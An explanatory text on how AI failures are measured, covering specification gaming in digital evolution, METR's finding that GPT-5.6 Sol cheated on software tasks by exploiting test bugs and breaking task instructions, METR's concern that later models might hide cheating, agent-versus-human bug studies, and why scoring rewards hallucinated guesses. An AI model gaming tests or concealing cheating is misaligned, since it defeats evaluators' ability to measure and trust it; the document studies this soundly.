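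Users noticed the bugs before tests detected them, but their complaints were hard to interpret because the three bugs produced different symptoms on different models at different times. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read, so they often couldn't examine the bad answers. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody at first connected them with that day's routine change. Anthropic announced on 12 September in its public log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the causes, more than five weeks after the first bug appeared.

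Sculley and colleagues had argued ten years earlier that testing before release is not enough, and recommended some simple checks on the running system. One is to compare how often a system predicts each outcome with how often that outcome occurs. If a fifth of all email is spam and a filter suddenly marks two fifths as spam, something has probably broken. This check wouldn't have worked for Claude, because nobody knows what proportion of its answers should be of any given kind. Counting Thai characters in answers to English questions would have revealed the second bug, and Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters.

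### Searches that find loopholes

Learning systems sometimes exploit bugs. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 firsthand accounts of these and similar surprises from researchers. Most of these stories had previously spread by word of mouth, like the one about the tanks.

Digital evolution imitates breeding. A program makes many random designs, tests each one, and gives it a score called its *fitness*. It copies the best designs with small random changes, discards most of the rest, and repeats this for many generations. Nobody tells the program how to solve the problem, so only the score guides it.

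In 1994 the computer scientist Karl Sims wanted to evolve simulated creatures that could walk. He scored each creature by its average speed along the ground over ten seconds. The creatures evolved into tall, rigid towers that gained speed by falling over, and some turned somersaults to go further. This happened without any bug in the simulated physics, because Sims had scored speed and falling is a much easier way to get it than walking. He fixed the problem by letting each creature collapse before he began to measure.

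Robert Feldt's 1997 example depended on a bug in a simulation. He was using an evolutionary search to find a program to control the brakes that stop an aircraft landing on a ship, and he expected it to take many generations. Almost at once, the search produced nearly perfect scores, even for heavy bombers. The simulation stored the force on the aircraft as a number of limited size, and a larger number rolled over to zero, as an old car's mileage counter does after 99,999. A controller that braked with enormous force could therefore register as using none and get a perfect score for being gentle on the pilot. On a real ship, it would have torn the aircraft apart. Feldt became suspicious because the scores were too good, and he later proposed using evolution deliberately to find bugs in software.

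In 1996, Adrian Thompson, an engineer at the University of Sussex, evolved a circuit directly on a reprogrammable chip instead of in a simulator. He scored each design by how well it distinguished a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one. The final circuit worked without the clock that engineers normally use to keep such circuits in step. Some of its cells had no wired connection to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson disabled them, apparently because they affected their neighbours through the physics of the chip. The design also did worse when he moved it to another part of the same chip. The circuit could do the task without exploiting a bug, but only under conditions like those in which it had evolved. An engineer would have assumed that a good design should work on any chip, but the scoring did not require this.

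### Whose mistake it was

In all three cases the search achieved the goal people had set. The errors were in the goal or, in Feldt's case, in the simulator that measured it. Lehman and colleagues describe how the computer scientist William Punch evolved low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms for a group of physicists. The best arrangement put every atom at the same point. The physicists asked why his program had violated the laws of physics, and his team asked why the physicists' model had allowed it. Punch's team had the better argument, since the model was the program's only information about physics. The physicists corrected the model, but the search found another impossible arrangement, and they gave up on the collaboration.

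People also exploit a badly chosen measure. If a call centre pays its staff for each call they finish, some will hang up on difficult customers. They know this isn't what their employer wants, whereas the simulation that produced Sims's towers contained no information about what he wanted beyond the score.

Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI also trained models to summarise news articles and posts from the discussion site Reddit. The models mostly copied whole sentences, and labellers preferred the results to summaries written by people 84 per cent of the time for the news articles and 96 per cent for the posts. The researchers suspected that labellers were mainly checking whether each summary matched the source, which is quick to do when the sentences are identical. The code had no bug, and the model learned what the labellers rewarded. Copying also had an advantage, because copied sentences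 are usually true. The copying model's news summaries were accurate in 29 of 30 cases, compared with 19 of 30 for a model trained on human summaries.

### How cheating changed a measurement

The same problem now affects the tests that researchers use to measure the most capable language models. METR, a nonprofit research group, gives a model more than 100 software tasks, knowing roughly how long each takes a skilled person. It then estimates the model's *time horizon*, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour time horizon completes about half of the tasks that take skilled people two hours.

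In June 2026 METR (2026) reported that it could not get a robust figure for OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. The model had cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested in the same way. METR counts it as cheating when a model gets a better result by exploiting bugs in the test or by using methods that the task doesn't allow. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated those attempts:

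| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

The longest of these is nearly seven working weeks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, and the shortest is about the same as the figure for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6.

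The scoring rule can greatly affect the result. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 16 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure and 80 per cent if it counts as success. If the tester leaves out the five cheating attempts, the rate is three out of five, or 60 per cent. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate crosses 50 per cent, so it is below 16 hours if cheating counts as failure and above 16 hours under the other two rules.

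None of the three rules is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have solved those tasks honestly, though it probably could have solved some of them. Counting it as success treats finding a bug in the test as equivalent to doing the work. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval in the middle row is so wide. All three figures also depend on METR catching the cheating, since any it missed was counted as honest success.

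METR concluded that the model's software and research abilities were probably not far beyond those of other leading models. It based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores, which came from OpenAI. OpenAI also had the right to review the post before publication, although METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

It is harder to blame only the testers here than it was with Sims's towers. The testers were responsible for the bugs in the test. But while Sims's creatures had only the score to go on, METR's tasks come with written instructions, and some of the cheating broke them. An employee who broke such instructions could hardly claim to have misunderstood the job. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate is not a fixed property of the model.

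A later model that cheated less would be easier to measure, but METR says it might become more worried if future models showed far less cheating, because they might have learned to avoid detection. METR says that determining whether a model had stopped cheating or had only become better at hiding it would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

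## Bugs in code written by AI agents and by people

Coding agents now write a good deal of the software that people use. Studies of whether agents introduce more bugs than programmers do have reached conflicting results, largely because researchers counted different things.

Most of the evidence comes from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. To change a project there, a programmer or an agent submits a *pull request*, a proposed set of edits. Other people review it and, if they accept it, *merge* it into the project. Each pull request contains one or more *commits*, batches of edits saved with a short message.

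### Five ways to count bugs

Suppose an online shop promises free delivery on orders of £50 or more. An agent writes code that checks whether the total is more than £50, so a customer who spends exactly £50 has to pay for delivery.

One way to measure bugs is to count the problems reviewers find in pull requests. The count depends on how careful the reviewer is, and it usually includes complaints about untidy names as well as real errors.

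*Static analysis* software checks code without running it and warns about patterns that often cause trouble, such as a password written into the program. It applies the same checks to code written by people and by AI agents. It would miss the delivery bug because nothing in the code shows what the shop promised.

If customers complain, the shop may *revert*, or undo, the change. Reverts are easy to count, but programmers also revert working code when plans change, and they often fix small bugs without reverting anything.

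A programmer may instead correct the one faulty line. Researchers who study *survival* record how long each line lasts before somebody changes or deletes it. But programmers will also change a correct line if the shop raises its limit to £60, and a fault that nobody notices can last for years.

The *SZZ* method, named after the initials of its three inventors, tries to count only the changes that caused bugs. It works backwards from the repair:

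1. Find the commits whose messages contain words such as "fix" or "bug".
2. List the lines that each of these commits changed or deleted.
3. Look up which earlier commit last touched those lines, and blame that one.

In the example, SZZ would correctly attribute the bug to the agent. But if a programmer had renamed a variable on the faulty line before the repair, SZZ would attribute the bug to the programmer. If the bug was a missing line, the repair only adds code, so SZZ has no old line to trace.

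### Findings in review and warnings from software

CodeRabbit's *Our new report* (2025) presents evidence that AI code is worse. The company compared 320 open-source pull requests that showed signs of AI co-authorship with 150 that did not. It found 10.83 issues per AI pull request and 6.45 per human one. Logic errors were 75 per cent more common in the AI group, and readability problems were more than three times as common. People did worse in a few categories, including spelling, according to Help Net Security's *AI code looks fine until the review starts*.

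CodeRabbit sells an AI tool for reviewing code and recommends it at the end of the report, so it had a commercial reason to find a problem. It also could not confirm who had written the code. It counted pull requests as human-written if they showed no sign of AI, but some programmers use AI without leaving a trace. This would put some AI code in the human group and make the groups look more alike, so it is unlikely to explain the gap.

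Length might explain some of the gap, because CodeRabbit counted issues per pull request and longer pull requests have more room for issues. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) studied 37,623 pull requests by people and five commercial agents. The median human pull request changed 52 lines, while the agents' medians ranged from 61 to 495. If the AI pull requests in CodeRabbit's sample were also longer, the gap would be smaller per line than per pull request, and might disappear.

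The severity labels are hard to interpret too. Help Net Security reports 341 critical issues per 100 AI pull requests and 240 per 100 human ones. An average of 2.4 critical issues per human pull request seems high, which suggests the label is broad. Critical issues made up a smaller share of all issues in the AI group (31 per cent) than in the human group (37 per cent).

*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026), by Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, is the fairest comparison using static analysis because people and AI wrote code for the same purposes. The team collected 787,562 functions (small named pieces of a program) from open-source projects in Python, Java and C. They had AI models write their own versions from each function's written description, then ran the same checks on the human and AI code.

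The AI functions were about half as long as the human ones. The AI code had many simple, repetitive faults, such as inputs that a function accepts but never uses, while the human code had more of the problems typical of old projects that many people have edited. In Python and Java, the AI code had more security warnings, and more severe ones. In C, where programmers manage the computer's memory themselves, the human code had more of the severe warnings.

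The comparison was still a little unfair to the AI models, since they saw only a description, while the programmers knew the rest of the project. Improta and colleagues also tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 600 tasks. The checks found defects in about two thirds of its answers and security problems in about a third. But the tasks came from a set the team had chosen because its tasks tend to produce such problems, so these figures don't measure how often the model errs on ordinary work.

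Kraishan studied real pull requests and got a different result. A simple pattern search found at least one possible security weakness in 2.9 per cent of the agents' pull requests and 4.6 per cent of the human ones. The figure for Claude Code was 9.5 per cent, but its pull requests were by far the longest. A bug in the search can badly distort such counts. An early version of the search wrongly counted ordinary lines that load other files as a security weakness, which inflated the count for that weakness about 150-fold.

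### Reverts and traced bugs

Studies that follow code after people have merged it mostly report results more favorable to agents. Kraishan looked for reverts in the 90 days after each merge, using data from December 2024 to July 2025.

| Author | Merged pull requests | Reverted within 90 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% |
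| People | about 3,000 | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differed from people by more than chance could easily explain. The five agents' combined revert rate is 7.7 per cent, much lower than the human rate, but Codex wrote three quarters of their pull requests. Without Codex, the rate is 13.0 per cent, slightly higher than the human rate.

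The projects Codex worked on may also partly explain its low figure. The human pull requests came from 810 projects that agents also worked on, but the agents submitted only 9,750 pull requests to those projects. So at least 8,000 of the 17,756 pull requests in the Codex row must come from projects with no human pull requests in the comparison, and people on those projects may revert changes less often, whoever wrote the code.

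Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, counted reverted commits instead of pull requests, as part of a census of 180 million code collections. They also calculated an SZZ ratio. If an agent made 20 per cent of a project's commits, the ratio is 1 when those commits came just before 20 per cent of the bug fixes that people made, and 0.5 when they came just before 10 per cent.

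| Agent | Agent's commits reverted | Human commits reverted in the same projects | SZZ ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | 1.1% | 1.6% | 0.33 |
| OpenHands | 1.38% | 1.03% | 0.38 |
| Aider | 0.17% | 0.90% | 0.56 |

The human revert rates here are around 1 per cent, while Kraishan's was 11.5 per cent. A pull request can contain many commits, which accounts for some of the difference. Kraishan also looked for any commit with a revert-style message on the file that the pull request had changed most, which could pick up reverts of other people's changes to it.

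The SZZ ratios are low, but they probably make the agents look too good. Khosravani and Mockus used a rough version of SZZ that attributes each bug to the previous commit to the same file. They checked it against the line-by-line version on 357 cases, and the two agreed 99 per cent of the time on whether an agent or a person was responsible. The comparison with chance is a larger problem, because programmers often make several commits to one file in a row. The commit before a human bug fix will therefore usually be human, even if agents make just as many bugs. A better comparison would be with human commits that fix nothing. The ratio also leaves out any bug that an agent later fixed itself.

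*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) by Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh used line-by-line SZZ to look for bugs caused by 2,275 merged pull requests by agents and 2,275 by people, matched by project and period. The team divided each project's time with agents into four equal parts. In every part, a smaller share of the agents' pull requests than of people's had caused bugs. The difference was statistically significant only in the last part, and even there it was very small.

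The researchers admit that their tool is inaccurate. In an earlier test by others, only 39 per cent of the changes it flagged had caused a bug, and it missed a third of the changes that had. Random errors like these make any two groups look more alike. Suppose 10 per cent of human changes and 20 per cent of agents' changes cause bugs. A tool this inaccurate might flag about 17 per cent of the human changes and 23 per cent of the agents', so a doubling would look like an increase of a third. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that agents' merged code is not several times worse than people's, but it could easily have missed a smaller difference.

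### How long code survives

Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, tested how much a researcher's choices affect the result. They followed 854,139 lines that people and agents had added to 215 projects, and ran 88 analyses of how long the lines survived. They varied nine choices, including whether a change in spacing counts as a modification and whether to compare code only within the same project.

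Counting code that programmers copy in from elsewhere or generate automatically makes human code look much less durable than it is. Programmers tend to replace thousands of lines of such code at once. It made up about 34 per cent of the human lines but less than 4 per cent of the agents' lines. By the end of the study, people had modified 50 per cent of the human lines with this code included, and 30 per cent without it.

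In nearly all the analyses, code from agents that work under a developer's supervision, mostly Copilot, lasted longer than human code. In the initial setup, a line from one of these agents was about a quarter less likely than a human line to change at any given moment.

For Devin, which works more independently, the result depended on how the team calculated the margin of error. Deleting an old folder of 5,000 lines is a single decision, but an analysis that treats every line as independent counts it as 5,000 pieces of evidence. When the team treated lines as independent, 15 of 22 analyses comparing code across projects found that people modified Devin's code sooner than human code. When the team allowed for lines in the same project changing together, only 3 of the 22 did, no more than after shuffling the labels at random. No analysis found a difference between Devin's code and human code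 in the same project.

How long code survives is an indirect measure of bugs, since people also change good code to extend it. Rahman and colleagues describe two studies of bug fixes, and both were less favourable to agents. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the odds of a file needing a bug fix within 30 days were 1.62 times as high after an agent's pull request as after a human one. Xia and Miller found that agents' lines lasted about as long as people's, but that programmers made bug-fixing edits to the agents' lines at 1.49 times the rate.

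These results are fragile too. Rahman and colleagues re-ran five published designs on their own data, including these two, and in each case changing one choice was enough to change the result. Xia and Miller's finding depended on how bug fixes are identified. Many researchers identify them by searching for keywords, which can produce errors. In one of the earlier checks by Rahman's team, a program searching for "auth", as in "authentication", also matched "Co-authored-by", a phrase that agents add to their commit messages, so it put far too many changes to agents' code in the wrong category.

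### Easier tasks, strict reviewers and human edits

Even a perfect count of bugs would not settle the question if agents and people do different work. In this invented example, each completes 100 tasks:

| | Agents | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy tasks | 4 bugs in 80 tasks (5%) | 1 bug in 25 tasks (4%) |
| Hard tasks | 6 bugs in 20 tasks (30%) | 15 bugs in 75 tasks (20%) |
| All tasks | 10 bugs in 100 tasks (10%) | 16 bugs in 100 tasks (16%) |

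The agents have a higher bug rate than people on both easy and hard tasks, and their overall rate is lower only because people gave them mostly easy tasks. Statisticians call this *Simpson's paradox*. If both had done 50 easy tasks and 50 hard ones, with their bug rates unchanged, the agents would have produced 17.5 bugs and the people 12.

It is unclear how far this applies to the real studies. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that agents worked most often on documentation, testing and updates to the outside software a project relies on, which is often routine work. But Khosravani and Mockus report that, in a larger collection, 43 per cent of agents' pull requests added features, compared with 29 per cent of human ones. The mix of work also differed between pull requests and direct commits. Of Devin's pull requests that they could classify, 45 per cent added features, but only 21 per cent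 of its direct commits did. None of these categories measures how hard a task was.

Studies of merged code include only the changes that reviewers accepted, which also affects the results. Suppose agents and people each submit 100 changes. Of the agents' changes, 30 have bugs and reviewers reject 25 of those, so 5 of the 75 merged changes have bugs, or 6.7 per cent. Of the people's changes, 10 have bugs and reviewers reject 3 of those, so 7 of the 97 merged changes have bugs, or 7.2 per cent. The agents' merged code looks slightly better than the people's, although the agents submitted three times as many changes with bugs.

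Reviewers reject more of the agents' work than of people's. In the projects that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues studied, people merged about 85 per cent of human pull requests and between 43 and 84 per cent of the agents', depending on the agent. One reviewer told the agent Devin not to edit a certain file, and had to ask again because its next attempt hadn't fully undone the edit. But many rejections have nothing to do with bugs. The team cites a study by Peralta and colleagues in which only 36 per cent of rejected agent pull requests had failed at the task.

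CodeRabbit's result may differ from the others partly because CodeRabbit looked for problems in pull requests, whereas the studies of reverts and traced bugs followed code that had already passed review. Agents' code could have more faults than human code when it is submitted but about as many after review.

People also correct agents' code before merging it, so some of the code that researchers attribute to agents is partly human. Rahman and colleagues describe an audit of 325 merged pull requests that a widely used dataset attributes to agents. The agent had made the substantive changes in 67 per cent, the agent and a person had both made some in 22 per cent, a person had made them in 6 per cent, and the rest were unclear. Code attributed to people can also be partly AI-written, since programmers often use AI without mentioning it.

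The best remedy would be to randomise, as Dietterich recommended after his trouble with the insects. A company could toss a coin to decide whether an agent or a programmer does each task, then count the bugs in everything they submit, including what reviewers reject. None of these studies did that, so they can't show which of the two would make fewer bugs in the same job.

### Whether agents catch their own bugs

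*Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (Patel, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can remove their own bugs, using bugs that people had missed. In one case, a programmer changed Pytest, a tool for testing software, so that it recognised a folder of installed programs by looking for a standard marker file. Reviewers approved the change, but after 23 days it emerged that a popular program called conda doesn't create that file, so Pytest was running tests that belonged to other software. Another pull request fixed the bug two days later.

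The team collected 212 such pairs from 35 open-source projects. Each agent got the project and a description of the original task, with no mention of the later bug. The researchers ran the tests for the original task and hidden tests from the later repair. On average, eleven models completed the original task 60.7 per cent of the time, but completed it without the later bug only 14.8 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Opus 5, did so 24.5 per cent of the time.

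The models had difficulty noticing the bug. Five of them repaired it 91 per cent of the time when researchers described it and asked for a repair, but had avoided it unprompted only 20 per cent of the time. In one task, where the human repair was a single line, all eleven models changed a program so that it read a list of values twice, although the values could be read only once.

The team then gave three models some help. In one version, they told the model at the start to think about unusual cases that the description might not mention. In another, they had it review its finished code and fix any problems it found. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of original tasks completed, and the second is the share completed without the later bug.

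| Model | No help | Told to consider unusual cases | Reviewed its own code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84% / 18% | 83% / 32% | 70% / 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 78% / 25% | 75% / 33% | 68% / 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% / 17% | 45% / 14% | 57% / 18% |

Self-review caught some bugs in all three models' code but also broke working code. With it, GPT-5.6 Sol avoided the later bug in about 6 per cent more of the tasks, but failed the original task in about 15 per cent more. A warning at the start worked much better for that model than a review at the end, but the same warning made Claude Sonnet 5 worse on both measures.

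The human score on these tasks is necessarily zero, because each of the 212 bugs had already got past the programmer who wrote it and whoever reviewed it. The results therefore don't show that people are better at checking their own work. Claude Opus 5 avoided about a quarter of the bugs that people had let through. However, Patel and colleagues did not look for new bugs that the agents introduced and that neither set of tests would catch, and a collection of bugs made by agents would probably favour people. Some models may also have seen the later repairs in their training data, which would have raised their scores.

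Human self-review may fail for a similar reason. In Reason's terms, a programmer who types the wrong sign has made a slip, and she has a fair chance of seeing it when she rereads the code, because the code differs from what she meant. If she wrongly believes that every program creates the marker file, she has made a mistake. Her code does what she meant, so rereading it probably won't help unless something makes her doubt the belief. A colleague who uses conda might see the problem at once. A second AI model may be less useful than that colleague if it tends to miss the same things, as all eleven did with the list of values.

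### Twice as much code at the same error rate

Agents also affect the number of bugs by increasing the amount of code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that it would use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study used records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

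The company got close to its target in the tenth month. A developer's output rose by about 12 per cent on first using AI and kept rising over the following months. By the end, the company labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as written by AI. Pull requests had also become larger, so the developers had not simply split the same work into smaller pieces. Counting only merged pull requests gave a similar result. The share that developers reverted stayed flat, and so did the rate of later fixes.

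If the share of changes that cause bugs stays the same while the number of changes grows, the number of bugs grows too. If a company merges 4,000 changes a month and 2 per cent of them cause a serious bug, it has 80 serious bugs. At 8,000 changes and the same rate, it has 160, and it would have to halve the rate to 1 per cent to stay at 80. Each bug also takes up people's time. Patel and colleagues looked at five years of bug reports for Django, a popular tool for building websites, and found that a typical repaired bug had involved four people.

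Less careful checking may also partly explain the flat rate. He and colleagues found that each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests as before. Automated reviews soon covered more pull requests than human reviews did, and the people who still reviewed increasingly approved changes without comment. A revert happens only after somebody notices a problem, and in Patel's collection the median time between the original change and its repair was 88 days. Some bugs from the company's busiest months may therefore not have shown up by the time the study ended in April 2026.

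Elsewhere, the rate may have risen. CodeRabbit cites another report, which found that pull requests per author rose by 20 per cent in a year and incidents per pull request by 23.5 per cent. Together, those increases would mean about 1.48 times as many incidents per author (1.2 × 1.235). Neither figure shows that AI caused the extra incidents, since programmers who merge more changes in a hurry might well have more incidents even without AI.

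## Language models that guess instead of saying they do not know

Language models can get plain facts wrong. In May 2025, researchers asked one of them, DeepSeek-V3, for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai and told it to reply only if it knew. They asked three times and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

Researchers call a false statement that a language model presents as fact a *hallucination*, although it has little in common with human hallucinations. The birthday question comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), revised for *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). Kalai and his co-authors argue that learning to predict text leads a model to make some false statements even if all of the text is true. Later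 training could remove most of these, but the usual tests reward guessing.

### How predicting text produces falsehoods

Engineers begin with *pretraining*, in which they train the model to predict each next word in a huge collection of text. The collection contains many sentences like "She was born on 12 May", so the model learns that a date follows "born on". But it can learn which date only from text about that person. Without such text, the model still spreads some probability over the possible dates and generates one when it writes. The sentence is as fluent as a true one because its grammar follows patterns that are very common in the collection.

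OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, compares language models' errors to those of a program that sorts photographs of pets. With enough labelled photographs, the program can learn to tell cats from dogs. But if the labels are the pets' birthdays, even the best program will keep making errors, because a photograph doesn't show when a pet was born.

Some hallucinations repeat mistakes in the training text. Kalai and colleagues exclude these by assuming that the text has no errors, and they expect models trained on real text to produce more false statements than the minimum their theory predicts.

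### Writing true statements and recognising them

Their main result compares writing statements with judging them. They imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the same source as the training text, and half are false ones picked at random from all the plausible falsehoods. Any language model can take this test. If there are |E| plausible false statements, the model counts as accepting a statement when its probability of writing that statement is above 1/|E|, and as rejecting it otherwise. Then

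err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's own statements that are false, and err_iiv is its error rate on the test (IIV is short for "Is it valid?"). |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is the difference between how often the model writes statements that it accepts and how often those statements occur in the source text. The formula means that a model that matches its source text makes false statements at least about twice as often as it misjudges statements in the test.

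Suppose the source gives the birthdays of 100 people, each equally often, and the model has learned 80 of them. For each of the other 20 people, it gives all 365 dates the same probability. Pairing every person with every date produces 100 true statements and 36,400 false ones.

- The model writes each birthday it has learned with probability 1/100. This is far above 1/36,400, so it accepts all 80.
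- It writes each date for the other 20 people with probability 1/36,500. This is just below 1/36,400, so it rejects all of them, including the 20 right ones.
- It has therefore misjudged 20 of the 100 true statements and none of the false ones. True statements make up half the test, so err_iiv is 10 per cent.

The statements the model accepts make up 80 per cent of what it writes and 80 per cent of the source, so δ is zero. The inequality therefore implies that at least 19.7 per cent of the model's statements are false (20 minus 0.3 for |V|/|E|). The actual rate is 19.9 per cent, because the model guesses for 20 of the 100 people and each guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

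The same model could avoid false statements by writing "I don't know" for those 20 people, but it would then no longer imitate the source text. The statements it accepts would make up all of its output but only 80 per cent of the source, so δ would be 20 percentage points and the inequality would still hold.

The result promises little if any of the subtracted terms is large. With yes-or-no questions, for instance, there may be one false answer for every true one, so |V|/|E| is 1 and the lower limit disappears. (Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple-choice questions.)

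They expect δ to be small after pretraining because a small δ is a weak form of *calibration*. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70 per cent of the days for which she forecasts a 70 per cent chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. If a language model gave too little probability overall to the statements it accepts, raising all those probabilities by the same factor would improve its predictions, and pretraining tends to make such easy improvements. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, but less so after OpenAI trained it further.

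### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues estimate how often a pretrained model will have to guess, using a method that goes back to Turing. Suppose the training text mentions birthdays a million times, and 200,000 of those mentions are of people whose birthdays appear only once. Turing's estimate of the chance that the next mention will be of somebody new is the share of mentions that are one-offs, which is 20 per cent. The model can only guess birthdays that are not in the text, and nearly all its guesses will be wrong. A calibrated model should therefore get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

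The model may well reproduce the birthdays that appeared once in the text correctly. They matter because a large number of them suggests that many more birthdays are missing from the text.

The exact limit is lower than 20 per cent. With at least 99 per cent certainty,

err ≥ *s* − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

where *s* is the share of facts seen once, |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question (364 for a birthday), and *N* is the number of training examples. With a million examples and δ at zero, this guarantees an error rate of only about 8 per cent. With 100 million, it guarantees 18 per cent. It also assumes that the facts are random and unrelated, so that nothing about one person helps to predict another's birthday.

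Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, since every capital appears many times in their training text. But they are notorious for inventing references to books and articles, even though scholars mention real ones repeatedly. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks are worse than databases at storing titles. They explain mistakes in counting letters similarly. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", probably in part because it processes the word in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE". DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, counts them reliably.

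### How scoring rewards a guess

Developers train a model further after pretraining, partly to reduce hallucinations. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", and Kalai and colleagues argue that many hallucinations survive because of this scoring. Turing had described the same choice between a wrong result and no result for machines that do mathematics.

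Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or no answer. A model that is 60 per cent sure of an answer can expect 0.6 points on average by giving it, and it should answer even if it is only 1 per cent sure. If a wrong answer instead loses 3 points, answering when 60 per cent sure earns 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average, so not answering is better.

If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses *L* points, and the model's chance of being right is *c*, answering earns *c* − (1 − *c*)*L* points on average. This is above zero, the score for "I don't know", only if *c* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). A tester who wants answers only when the chance of being right is above *t* can therefore set *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*). A penalty of 1 makes answering worthwhile above 50 per cent, 3 above 75 per cent, and 9 above 90 per cent. Giving 75 per cent credit for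 "I don't know" and nothing for a wrong answer has the same effect as a penalty of 3.

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The exception, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" might get 3 or 4, while a fair answer containing hallucinations gets 5 or 6.

Training can reward guessing more directly. *KARL* (2026), a paper on teaching models where their knowledge ends, reports that rewarding only right answers improved accuracy but stopped models from saying they did not know. Giving 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer often had the opposite effect, and some models ended up refusing every question. Early in training, a model might be right only 30 per cent of the time. Answering would then score −0.4 on average, which is worse than the 0 for abstaining, so the model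 learns to abstain. It then gives few right answers to be rewarded for.

### Similar accuracy and three times the errors

OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |

o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than the other model, but it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. If each wrong answer lost one point, o4-mini would score −51 and the other model −4. A program that answered no questions would score 0, higher than either model.

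Kalai and colleagues repeated the comparison for the 2026 article. GPT-5-mini got 16.0 per cent of the 4,326 questions right and left 63.2 per cent unanswered, while o4-mini got 20.6 per cent right. They then told both models to make their best guess because only right answers would count. GPT-5-mini got 21.8 per cent right and o4-mini 20.2 per cent, and both got more than three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini could apparently answer slightly more questions correctly than o4-mini, and had scored lower at first because it answered fewer.

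In February 2026, they also tested a simple way to reduce hallucinations in four models. The model answers each question twice, then checks whether the answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one, and otherwise it says that it doesn't know. Each share of wrong answers below is the model's accuracy minus its score with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer.

| Model | Usual method: right / wrong | With the check: right / wrong |
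| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% / 28% | 61% / 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% / 44% | 42% / 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% / 47% | 36% / 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% / 30% | 34% / 20% |

The check removed at least a third of each model's wrong answers, and about two thirds for the first three models. It also made every model less accurate, because two answers can disagree even when the first is right, so a company that ranked its models by accuracy would reject the check.

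### Telling the model what a wrong answer costs

Kalai and colleagues don't think adding more tests for hallucination will help much, because developers will still care more about the well-known benchmarks. They want those benchmarks to state a scoring rule with each question, an approach they call an *open rubric*. A developer could then measure whether a model guesses when wrong answers carry no penalty and declines to answer when the penalty is large.

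In their experiment, stating the rule helped. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. The consistency check now improved all four models' scores at every penalty, including zero. (At zero the models used a different check, which picked the better of the two answers instead of allowing silence.)

The models still answered too often. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by refusing every question. A negative score with a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75 per cent of the answers a model chose to give were right, although the instructions made answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right was above 75 per cent. Kalai and colleagues call this strong overconfidence.

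Asking a model to state its confidence measures something slightly different from whether it will say it does not know. A model could answer every question wrongly, give each answer 0 per cent confidence, and be perfectly calibrated. A reader who ignored the percentages would still have a list of false answers.

### Whether the scoring is to blame

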